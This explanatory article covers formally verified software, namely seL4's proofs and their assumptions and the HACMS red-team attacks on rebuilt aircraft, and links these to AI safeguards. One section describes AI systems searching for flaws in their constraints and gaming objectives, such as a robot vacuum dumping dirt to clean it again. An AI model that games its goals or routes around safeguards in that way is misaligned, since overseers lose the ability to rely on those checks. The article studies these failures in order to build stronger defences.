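# Formally verified software that withstood red teams and fuzzing, and what it suggests for AI safeguards

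## Proofs, tests and attackers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification of what it must do or must never do, with a computer checking the proof. Correctness proofs for programs go back to at least the 1960s, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of the seL4 kernel, says they were long too limited in scale and depth to help much in practice. Researchers have since verified operating-system kernels, compilers, file systems and cryptographic code. Nearly all other software still relies on testing, and attackers keep finding flaws in it.

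Outsiders have tried unusually hard to break two of the verified programs, seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core reduced to a few mechanisms, with drivers and services running outside it. A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA (later Data61) built it to keep the programs running on it isolated from one another. The team also proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do only what their specification allows. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into a processor's assembly language. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, wrote it and proved that the translated program behaves as the original prescribes.

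### A function with one bad length

A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory that a program sets aside for data. A buffer overflow occurs when the program copies in more data than the block can hold and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. According to *CWE-120*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, the usual consequences are that the program crashes, hangs or runs code supplied by an attacker. In *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US agencies CISA and the FBI called these faults "unforgivable defects" because manufacturers have known effective remedies for twenty years and still ship products with these defects.

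Here is a small C function that copies a message into a buffer of 24 bytes.

```c
char buf[24];

int store(const char *msg, size_t n) {
    if (n > 24) return -1;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = msg[i];
    buf[n] = 0;
    return 0;
}
```

The message `msg` has `n` bytes, and the buffer's positions run from 0 to 23. The first line of the body returns an error if the message is longer than 24 bytes. The loop copies the message byte by byte, and the next line writes a zero after the last byte, which marks the end of a string in C.

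The programmer included a check for overflows, but it was off by one. A message of exactly 24 bytes passes the check and fills positions 0 to 23, so the closing zero goes to position 24, outside the buffer. Shorter messages fit and longer ones get an error, so only this length does damage. If the next byte in memory records whether the user still has to give a password, the stray zero switches that requirement off. MITRE warns that code which limits the length of a copy is still prone to this kind of error.

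The safety property that the function should have is a statement about all inputs:

> For all messages `msg` and all lengths `n`, every position *i* that `store` writes satisfies 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 23.

One counterexample refutes a claim of this form, and any 24-byte message is one. Changing `n > 24` to `n >= 24` repairs the function, and the proof has two cases. If `n` is 24 or more, the function returns before it writes anything. If `n` is 23 or less, the loop writes only to positions below `n`, so at most 22, and the closing zero goes to position `n`, which is at most 23. These cases cover every length, and the proof doesn't depend on the message's content, so it holds for all of the roughly 2.5 × 10⁵⁵ messages the repaired function accepts.

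Try the same argument on the faulty version and it breaks down at `n` = 24, where it would need 24 to be at most 23. Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), describes verification as working in this way: it yields either a proof over the whole domain of inputs or a counterexample that tells the programmer what to repair. (In practice there is a third outcome, in which the proof attempt stalls and an expert has to find out why.)

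For a function this short, a proof on paper is good enough. Longer proofs become tedious, and people make mistakes in them or stop reading. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) proved a two-line loop correct and then wrote that the "pomp and length" of his proof infuriated him. Verification projects therefore write their proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which is software that checks every step. The checker could also contain a mistake, so designers try to limit how much of it everyone has to trust. The seL4 project, which uses Isabelle/HOL, counts this small trusted part among the strengths of its proofs.

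The claim about positions 0 to 23 is weak, since a version of `store` that did nothing would satisfy it. A fuller specification would require that, for any message of up to 23 bytes, the buffer end up holding the message followed by a zero. For longer messages, `store` would have to return −1 and leave the buffer unchanged. No other memory could change in either case. A program has functional correctness when its specification allows everything the program does.

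Such a specification excludes attacks that nobody listed in it. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker who could inject code could make the service answer zero, which the specification forbids, so a valid proof that the service meets its specification implies that no such injection is possible. This is a good argument against complete takeover. Because the specification demands so little, the argument is weaker against a less powerful attacker, who might corrupt one of the numbers and make every sum wrong but still positive.

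### What the proof takes for granted

Verification theorems have conditions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write the general form as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For `store`, φ includes the assumption that `msg` has `n` bytes. If a caller announced 20 bytes but supplied 5, the function would also copy the next 15 bytes in memory, possibly including a password, though every write would still land inside the buffer. In 2014, researchers found a similar flaw, Heartbleed, in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL. According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, a missing bounds check let attackers extract secret keys.

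The requirements ψ can also be wrong, and no proof can rule this out, because there is no second formal definition of "what we wanted" to compare them with. Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code.

The proof about `store` also assumes that the compiler translates the C faithfully, that the processor executes the instructions as its manual describes, and that the operating system keeps other programs out of this one's memory. All of these, along with the function itself, belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold, whether or not anyone has proved it correct. The size of this base matters because, as Dijkstra pointed out, if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with a probability of something like *p*ᴺ. For a hundred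 components at 99% each, that is about 37%. An unproved component can also undo the benefit of a proved one. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the support code beneath a verified program.

### Testing by sample

A test runs the program on one input and checks the result. Dijkstra used a multiplication circuit to show how few of the possible inputs testing can cover. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

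That is slightly too strong, because testing does prove correctness when the set of inputs is small enough to run through completely, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes. A machine that performs a billion multiplications a second could now test Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ pairs in about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs would take the same machine about 10²² years. For most programs worth attacking, testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

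Fuzzing makes the sample much larger by automatically running a program on many generated inputs to find failures, and it also steers the choice of inputs. Steering can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory (2023), Marcel Böhme considered a program that fails only on the four-character input "bad!". A fuzzer that generates four random bytes needs about four billion attempts on average (256⁴). One that starts from "bad?" and changes one random character to a random value needs about a thousand, because it picks the right position one time in four and the right value one time in 256. More advanced fuzzers find such near misses themselves by tracking which inputs make the program run new code.

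A fuzzer that picks lengths at random between 0 and 65,535 would try 24, the length that triggers the bug in the faulty `store`, about once in 65,536 attempts, which takes seconds or minutes. It would also have to detect the damage. A program can keep running normally after one stray zero, so testers often add tools that check every memory access as the program runs. CISA and the FBI recommend both fuzzing and such tools. If the fuzzer then ran for a month on the repaired version and found nothing, that would be evidence that the repair works, and it could even give a statistical bound on the failure rate for inputs drawn in the same way. The two-case proof also rules out the bug for lengths and contents that the fuzzer never tried.

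A red team is a group of experts hired to test a system by attacking it. Its members mostly try strategies rather than single inputs. They read the documentation, guess where the designers were careless, and combine small faults into a larger one, so they find flaws that a fuzzer would miss. But they can try only a sample of the possible attacks in the time they have. If they fail to get in, a better team, or the same team with another month, might still succeed.

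### Random use and attackers

A flaw that one random input in four billion triggers would hardly affect ordinary users, but its rarity gives little protection against attackers, who choose their inputs. Anyone who reads the source of `store` can see that 24 is the length to try, and needs only one attempt. Godefroid (2020) notes in *Fuzzing* that buffer overflows typically appear only in hard-to-find corner cases, and distinguishes the vulnerability, the programming error, from the exploit, the code somebody writes to take advantage of it.

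In 2011, the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed car makers that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. According to Fisher and colleagues, one way in was the Bluetooth interface, where the code misused `strcpy`, the copying function in one of MITRE's examples of an overflow. Another was a song file that played perfectly on a PC but contained extra data, which overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player and let the researchers run their own code. Drivers could have played ordinary discs for the life of the car without coming across that input.

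Makers of safety-critical software have traditionally planned for random, independent failures, for which a low measured failure rate is good evidence. A low failure rate is not enough for security, because an informed adversary "can drive a system into its failure modes", as Fisher and colleagues put it. Even small systems can be hard to secure. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes cryptographic protocols of two to five messages in which people found bugs years after publication, because an opponent may alter any message at will. *AI safety mindset*, an essay that applies these ideas to AI, says that a bridge builder needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that defeats every attack its opponents can carry out. A record of failed attacks is only probabilistic evidence that a design meets that standard.

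### Why AI safety researchers cite these cases

Fuzzers, red teams and criminals all carry out adversarial search: they look for inputs or actions that defeat a safeguard, meaning a mechanism that should stop a system, its users or an attacker from causing a specified harm. Many people who work on AI safety expect capable AI systems to do the same, with or without hostile intent. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, keeps dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* argues that malice is unnecessary, since a system built to find out what is true will also find where its designers' assumptions are false. Attackers have also broken most of the defences that researchers proposed to protect learned models from inputs crafted to fool them, and *Some Lessons from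 Adversarial Machine Learning*, by a computer security specialist, offers that history to alignment researchers as a warning. All this suggests that strong enough optimization finds the flaws in whatever constrains it. Verified software is the best-known apparent exception, because no amount of searching turns up a counterexample to a true theorem. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base a whole programme on the point that a system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. Others who work with formal methods claim much less. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* holds that specifications can capture what we want from, say, a pure function, but predicts that any specification of human values will be exploitable.

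## What was proved about the seL4 microkernel

An operating-system kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where any bug could cause arbitrary damage because nothing protects the rest of the machine from it. The kernel is therefore part of the trusted computing base of every program that runs on it. Mainstream kernels such as Linux also keep drivers, file systems and network code in privileged mode, which adds up to millions of lines. A microkernel leaves all of that to ordinary programs. When the NICTA team finished its first proof in 2009, seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The team's paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, concluded that full verification was feasible for programs of about 10,000 lines of C, though expensive.

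### What the kernel does

seL4 provides only a few mechanisms. It runs threads, the separate strands of execution within programs, and picks which one gets the processor next. It maintains address spaces, which determine the memory each program can reach. It also carries messages between threads and turns interrupts from devices into messages for the drivers.

The kernel keeps its own data in objects, such as one for each thread and one for each endpoint, through which one thread passes a message to another. Programs can refer to these objects only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that also specify the holder's rights over the object. The kernel stores all capabilities where programs can't reach them. A thread can't stop another thread unless it has a capability to that thread's object, and it can't send to an endpoint unless it has a capability with the right to send.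 To find out what a program could affect, an analyst therefore has to check which capabilities it holds and which others it could obtain.

Most kernels manage the allocation of memory for their own data. seL4 gives free memory to a manager outside the kernel, which divides it and requests that the kernel turn the pieces into threads, endpoints or ordinary program memory. This made the proof easier because the team only had to show that the mechanism works, not that any allocation policy makes sense. The manager is still in the trusted computing base, but others can verify it separately.

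### Designing for the proof

The kernel's designers wanted speed and the verifiers wanted simplicity, so both groups worked from a shared prototype in Haskell, a programming language in which side effects are explicit. The designers could run real programs on the prototype through a hardware simulator, and the verifiers could import it into Isabelle/HOL and reason about it. The team then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast. The proof is about the C code itself, so it does not assume that the rewrite was faithful to the prototype.

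The developers' main concern was to avoid concurrency. If an interrupt can suspend the kernel halfway through an operation and start another, the proof has to cover every way the two could interleave. seL4 therefore disables interrupts while the kernel runs. This is harmless for most operations because they are short, but deleting an object can take almost arbitrarily long, so the developers added a few points in the code where the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it backs out completely, handles the interrupt and restarts the deletion. The developers also limited the verification to a single processor.

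The C programmers could not take the address of a local variable, call a function through a pointer or use `goto`. They also didn't trust the GCC compiler to handle bitfields (which pack several small values into one machine word) predictably, so they wrote a tool that generates the C code for bitfields and a proof that the code is correct. The kernel still performed about as well as other fast microkernels in its family.

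### From specification to machine code

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. The executable specification, which comes from the Haskell prototype, defines the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C program.

For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which chooses the next thread, pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires it to take turns among the ready threads of highest priority. If thread P has priority 10, threads Q and R have priority 5, and all three are ready, the abstract specification allows any of them or the idle thread. The executable specification allows only P, so the C code must also choose P.

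A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification, just as a version of `store` that did nothing would never write outside its buffer. Anyone who relies on priorities therefore needs the theorem about the executable specification.

Refinement connects the levels. It is a proof that every behaviour of a detailed description is also a behaviour of a more abstract one. Let σ be a state of the abstract system and *s* a state of the concrete one, and let *R*(σ, *s*) mean that the two represent the same situation. For instance, σ may contain a tree of capabilities where *s* contains a linked list with the same entries. The team proved a statement of this form for every kind of transition:

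> For all σ, *s* and *s*′: if *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the concrete system can go from *s* to *s*′, then there is a σ′ such that the abstract system can go from σ to σ′ and *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds.

If the two systems start in corresponding states, they still correspond after one step, and hence after two, and after any number. For everything that is visible from outside the kernel, *R* has to be equality, so no program can notice a difference. With *A* for the abstract specification, *E* for the executable one and *C* for the C program, the main result is short:

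> *E* refines *A*, and *C* refines *E*. Therefore *C* refines *A*.

The model's transitions include those of the programs running on the kernel, which can change any memory they have access to in any way and call the kernel at any time. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones, and it rules out code injection into the kernel. Buffer overflows are impossible too, since the team had to prove that every array access stays within bounds.

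The 2009 theorem stopped at the C code. Researchers later extended it to the machine code for ARMv7, a family of 32-bit processors. An automatic tool checks that the compiled kernel does what the C code prescribes, so a compiler bug that affected the kernel would make the check fail. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, a guide by the seL4 Foundation, which now oversees the kernel, two of the automated provers used in this step give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL.

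### Invariants

Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves. A simple one is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Refinement depends on such properties because the C code would not match its specification if, for example, two thread objects shared the same bytes. The team had to prove that the kernel never reaches such a state.

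A more complicated group of invariants makes it safe to reuse memory. Before the kernel reuses a block, every old reference to it must be gone, or whoever holds one could tamper with the block's new contents. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so seL4 records which capability came from which. The team proved that every object in use has a capability in the right place in that record, and that the object and its capability together contain enough information to find everything that refers to the object. This lets the kernel do a quick pointer comparison instead of a search.

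There are about 80 such invariants. Proving them takes a lot of work because any function in the kernel might break one, including functions unrelated to the data it describes. For instance, proving that the list of ready threads is well formed means showing that no other code that changes a pointer can damage it. In the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification, the team spent 80% of the effort on invariants and 20% on the correspondence itself.

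### Effort and defects

The specifications, prototype and C code took about 2.5 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse and 11 on seL4 itself. The first refinement took almost three times as much work as the second, so invariants alone probably took six or seven of those 11 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covered.

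The team expected a similar kernel and its proof to take 8 person-years, twice the standard estimate for building a kernel without a proof. Changes to the kernel also require more proof work. One new system call took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but violated assumptions that the whole proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

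The proof attempts uncovered many bugs. During the first refinement, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input. The second refinement turned up 160 bugs in the C code. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or updates that someone had forgotten to make everywhere, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security vulnerability. Testing, early use and static analysis (tools that look for faults without running the program) had found only 16 of the 160, even though the program was small, its programmers were experts and the mistakes were mostly simple. This was not a controlled comparison, and more testing would presumably have found more of the bugs.

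The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. New code still has bugs until someone verifies it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists several faults found during proofs about a new version of the scheduler.

### The security theorems

Functional correctness doesn't make a system secure, because the specification could allow one program to interfere with another. The developers therefore proved further theorems about the specification, which also hold for the code because the code refines the specification.

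These theorems start from a policy, which lists the components of a system and what each may do to the others. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two results. The first, authority confinement, is that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, however long the system runs and whatever capabilities the components pass around. The second is integrity:

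> When a component acts, it changes only the parts of the system's state that the policy allows it to change.

Integrity would be worth little without confinement, since a component could first acquire the right to overwrite its neighbour and then legitimately use it.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives an example with two components, A and B. A has a capability to send to an endpoint, B has one to receive from it, and A has no other authority over anything outside itself. Whatever code A runs, and whatever system calls it makes, the developers' example leaves it able to change only:

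- A itself
- B's thread state, since a thread that was waiting for a message can continue when one arrives
- B's message buffer, which receives the content

A can't touch the rest of B's memory or any third component. An attacker who has taken over A completely can't either, because the theorem holds whatever code A runs. But the theorem doesn't cover what B does with the message. If B carries out every command it receives, A can make it do anything B has the authority to do. The engineers who later built aircraft software on seL4 therefore also had to make sure that the receiving components checked their messages.

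Confidentiality concerns what information can reach a component. Suppose a third component, C, holds an encryption key, and the policy lets no information flow from C to A. Noninterference means that A observes exactly the same things in any two runs that differ only in the key, so nothing it observes can depend on the key. The seL4 version is "intransitive", which means that a policy can let C's information reach A through B, such as an encryption program, without letting it flow from C to A directly.

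Ordinary refinement doesn't preserve confidentiality. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread also lets it pick according to the bits of one program's key, and another program could then read the key from the order in which threads run. Confidentiality therefore needed a separate proof, which Murray, Matichuk and colleagues completed for 8,830 lines of C in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013).

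That theorem has stricter conditions than the integrity theorem. In a talk about the proof, NICTA (2013) listed three restrictions: devices may not access memory directly, the kernel may not deliver device interrupts, and the channels between partitions must stay fixed. The kernel also has to divide time among groups of components by a schedule that doesn't depend on what they do. Until 2026, developers had to build a single schedule into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, added and verified a way to load new schedules while the system runs. The system can now use one schedule during start-up and another in normal operation.

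All these results also depend on a correct set-up. If A starts with write access to B's memory, integrity will not protect B. A real system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, too many to set up by hand, so the developers wrote a program that creates them from a description. They have verified that program for one ARMv7 configuration.

### What the proofs assume

In 2009, the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the kernel's boot code were correct. On some processors, the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct, but it still depends on the other three assumptions.

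| Assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | No longer needed where the proof reaches the machine code |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | Still needed |
| The processor works as the model describes and nobody has tampered with it | Still needed |
| The kernel manages caches and stored address translations correctly | Still needed |
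| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state (about 1,200 lines) | Still needed; the team once verified the design of an earlier version |
| Devices that access memory directly don't overwrite the kernel | Still needed |
| Programs can't learn secrets from timing | Outside the confidentiality theorem; researchers are working on it |

Many network cards and disk controllers use direct memory access, which lets them write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a hardware unit that can restrict these devices, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that none of the proofs cover it. The theorems apply only if every such device has a verified driver or is left out of the system.

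The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing leaks, because its model contains no clock. A program can sometimes infer what another is doing from how long its own operations take, for instance when they slow down because the other program has pushed the first program's data out of a shared cache. Researchers at the University of New South Wales are trying to prove that seL4 can prevent such leaks, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a progress report on that work.

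The developers also acknowledge a weakness in how they handle virtual memory, which translates the addresses programs use into physical ones. They proved a list of conditions for the kernel itself to use virtual memory safely, but they did not prove that the list is complete. The seL4 Foundation considers errors in these assumptions much more likely than a bug in Isabelle/HOL. That has been right so far. The July 2026 release fixed faults in cache maintenance and context switching that affected verified configurations too.

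### Which versions are verified

Each proof applies to a particular configuration, meaning a processor architecture and a set of build options. The table shows the status of the proofs after the results Proofcraft announced in June and August 2026. Hypervisor support lets the kernel run whole operating systems such as Linux as guests.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
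|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor support | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) with hypervisor support | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with the new real-time scheduler | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
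| Several cores under one kernel | No | No | No | No |

The machine-code entry for RISC-V is based on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which reports a proof of correct compilation for that architecture. But the Foundation's list of configurations mentions such a proof only for ARMv7.

The August result matters because most phones and many newer embedded computers use AArch64. Proofcraft had to deal with processor state that stays in registers when the kernel switches programs, such as floating-point state, which could otherwise expose one program's data to the next. On x86, which most servers and many personal computers use, there is still no proof that the kernel isolates programs from one another. The functional correctness proof for x86 also leaves out the fast path, an optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages.

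The real-time scheduler is the largest new feature since the original proof. It is for systems such as cars, where critical programs must meet their deadlines while sharing a processor with less critical ones. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

Multicore processors remain the largest gap in the proof, since almost every new computer has one. The refinement argument takes one kernel step at a time and assumes that nothing else changes the kernel's data during that step, but when two cores run the same kernel at once, either can change data the other is using. In the talk *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) qualified the slogan "the world's most highly assured operating system kernel" with "only when running on a single core". People use a multicore version, but it has no proof, and they have found bugs in it.

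Proofcraft's solution is to run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, so most of the existing proof can stay as it is. Proofcraft reported progress on this design in April 2026, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

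## How two aircraft were rebuilt and attacked

In August 2012, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether engineers could build a secure vehicle on top of a formally verified kernel. Researchers had three 18-month phases to rebuild the software of several vehicles. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start and after each phase.

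Two of the vehicles were aircraft. One was a small quadcopter based on commercial parts, called the SMACCMcopter. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that weighs about two tonnes and can fly with or without pilots. Everyone in the programme could work on the quadcopter, but only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter's software. The researchers therefore developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the aircraft project had a budget of $18 million. The avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, Boeing, the University of Minnesota and the developers of seL4 worked on it together. Another team worked on ground vehicles.

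### The rules of the contest

HACMS assumed that attackers know everything about a vehicle, including its architecture, its source code and how its developers designed it, but have no physical access to it. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once. The programme relaxed the limit on physical access towards the end, when the red team attacked the helicopter through its USB socket.

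The programme managers and the aircraft team also left several kinds of attack out of scope:

- Hardware faults. The programme assumed that all hardware works correctly.
- Jamming. Nobody can keep others off the radio spectrum, so the team couldn't promise that commands would always arrive. It could only require the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a planned procedure when the link fails.
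- A stolen operator identity. The team assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because it did not want to limit in advance what the military could do with it. Someone who takes over an operator's identity has the same freedom.
- Broken cryptography. The analysis assumed that the encryption was strong and correctly programmed.

Each of the first three exclusions appears in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, or in the programme managers' account, and the last appears in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

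Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the red team. Its partner Assured Information Security did most of the penetration testing, and Oxford University developed tools that search mathematical models of programs for faults. The testers had all the documentation and source code and, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, also took part in design meetings. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, says they studied how a vehicle behaved, guessed where its designers had run short of time or resources, took the software apart and tried attacks on the likely weak points. They used what they learned from each attempt to plan the next.

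After each assessment, the red team told the developers what it had found so they could fix it. The final vehicles had therefore been through several rounds of expert criticism as well as formal verification.

### Breaking into the original aircraft

The red team had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. While the quadcopter was in the air, the attackers connected to it, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. They could also hijack its unencrypted communications or flood it with messages. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

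Boeing's engineers believed their helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The red team compromised it within an hour. Cofer and colleagues attribute this to configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. The attackers then moved to the flight-control computer, and by the end they could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

The helicopter's designers had planned for safety rather than security. Its mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running as one large application on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part could reach the rest.

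### Keeping the camera away from the controls

Both aircraft have two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and keeps the aircraft stable. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, directs the flight plan and runs the camera. Since the mission computer is the one with connections to the outside world, the developers concentrated on it. They wanted it to enforce four properties:

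1. Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
2. Cryptographic keys don't leak.
3. The mission computer sends the flight computer no other messages.
4. Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, can't influence how the aircraft flies.

*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) describes an attack on an unprotected version of the quadcopter. The red team entered the camera software over Wi-Fi and used a memory fault there to reach the encryption keys. The attackers replaced the keys with their own, so the quadcopter accepted their ground station and no longer obeyed the real one.

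The rebuilt quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, with the following components on top. The flight computer and the ground station are at the two ends.

```
ground <-> radio <-> crypto <-> network <-> flight
station    link      component  driver      computer
                        ^
                        |
                        v
              Linux virtual machine
               (camera and Wi-Fi)
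```

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that can run a whole operating system. The developers assumed that attackers would take over this one, because Linux and the camera software running in it were likely to contain vulnerabilities.

The network driver accepts messages only from the crypto component, which checks their authentication. If the crypto component forwards only valid commands, Linux cannot send its own messages to the flight computer. Linux can exchange messages with the crypto component but cannot access its memory, where the keys are stored, so the attack through the camera no longer works.

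By this reasoning, the four properties hold if seL4 enforces the boundaries between components and the crypto component behaves correctly. The integrity theorem covers the boundaries but not the crypto component's behaviour.

### Rebuilding the helicopter in steps

Boeing's engineers changed the helicopter gradually, because few organisations can afford to scrap a working system and start again. The programme called this a "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes.

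In Phase 1, the engineers put the existing mission software, together with its copy of Linux, inside a single virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, because an attacker in the virtual machine could still reach everything they could before. But it let the engineers start splitting the software into parts while the aircraft still worked.

They then divided it into partitions. The camera software and the software that records flight data each got a virtual machine with its own Linux. The parts still had to communicate, so the engineers connected them with channels that were as narrow as possible. Smaller partitions contain attacks better, but they cost more to build and make the software slower because they have to exchange more messages.

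Finally, in Phase 2, they began to replace the critical parts that handled ground station communication, cryptography and mission management with new components that ran directly on seL4, without Linux. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine because rewriting it would have taken too much work for the benefit. An attacker in that partition could still send false data, so the mission manager checked the data it received from the camera.

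The developers wrote most of the new components in Ivory, a language that Galois designed for the programme. Ivory compiles to C but leaves out the features that make C dangerous. Arrays have a fixed length, pointers can't be null, and programs can't do pointer arithmetic or allocate memory dynamically. Ivory's type system rejects programs that could access memory they shouldn't, so the stray zero that `store` writes outside its buffer couldn't occur. Ivory doesn't check whether a program computes the right result, so a component could still send the helicopter to the wrong place.

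By Phase 3, the engineers had also used Ivory for the outer control loops of the helicopter's flight computer and for its input and output. They kept that computer's operating system, VxWorks, because the hardware required it. VxWorks is a commercial product without a correctness proof, but they considered keeping it acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

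Collins Aerospace, formerly Rockwell Collins, has continued this work. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a mission computer for small drones that runs seL4, several virtual machines and components written in Rust, a more widely used memory-safe language.

### Checking the design and generating the configuration

An architecture diagram is useful only if the design has the right properties and the aircraft's software matches the diagram. The team described the architecture in AADL, a language for modelling embedded systems, and analysed the model with two tools.

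The Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, or AGREE, works with contracts. A component's contract states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. AGREE tries to prove a statement of this form:

> If the system's assumptions hold and every component meets its contract, then the system provides its guarantee.

The team used AGREE to check how the helicopter handles several ground stations with different levels of authority. Suppose a station that may steer the camera but not the aircraft sends a new waypoint. One component might guarantee that it labels every message with its true sender, and another that it drops every request above the sender's level if the labels are correct. AGREE would then try to prove from these guarantees that the helicopter never acts on the waypoint. If the model allowed a message to bypass the authority check, AGREE would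 produce a scenario in which the helicopter acts on it.

AGREE takes the contracts of the lowest-level components for granted. Developers had to establish those by other means, which could include ordinary testing.

Resolute, the other tool, builds an assurance case, which is a tree of claims with the evidence for each. For example, the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station depends on two other claims, that the encryption algorithm works and that every command passes through the component that decrypts it. Resolute checks the second claim by following messages through the model, and repeats the check whenever the architecture changes. People have to supply the evidence that the encryption algorithm works.

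The developers then used CAmkES, a component platform, to turn the model into a running system for the mission computer. An engineer describes the components and their connections, and CAmkES generates the communication code and a list of the capabilities each component should have at the start. It also generates a proof in Isabelle/HOL that these capabilities allow the connections in the description and no others.

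Another tool, Trusted Build, generated complete system images from the AADL model, including the scheduling and communication code for seL4, VxWorks, eChronos and Linux. Most of Trusted Build was not formally verified, although the team verified the basic communication code it used on seL4.

### Where the proofs stopped

These methods gave some parts of the aircraft much more assurance than others. The table shows each part's level of assurance as of 2018, when the developers published their accounts.

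| Part | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 on ARMv7 | Functional correctness and the security theorems, down to machine code |
| seL4 on ARMv7 with hypervisor support | Functional correctness |
| Components in Ivory | Memory safety |
| Cryptography | Assumed correct |
| Helicopter's network component | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Communication code from CAmkES | Complete proof for one kind of connection |
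| Program that sets up the capabilities | Proof about a detailed model, but not yet about the code |
| VxWorks | No proof |
| Linux and the camera software | None, and the developers expected vulnerabilities |
| Security of the whole aircraft | Informal argument |

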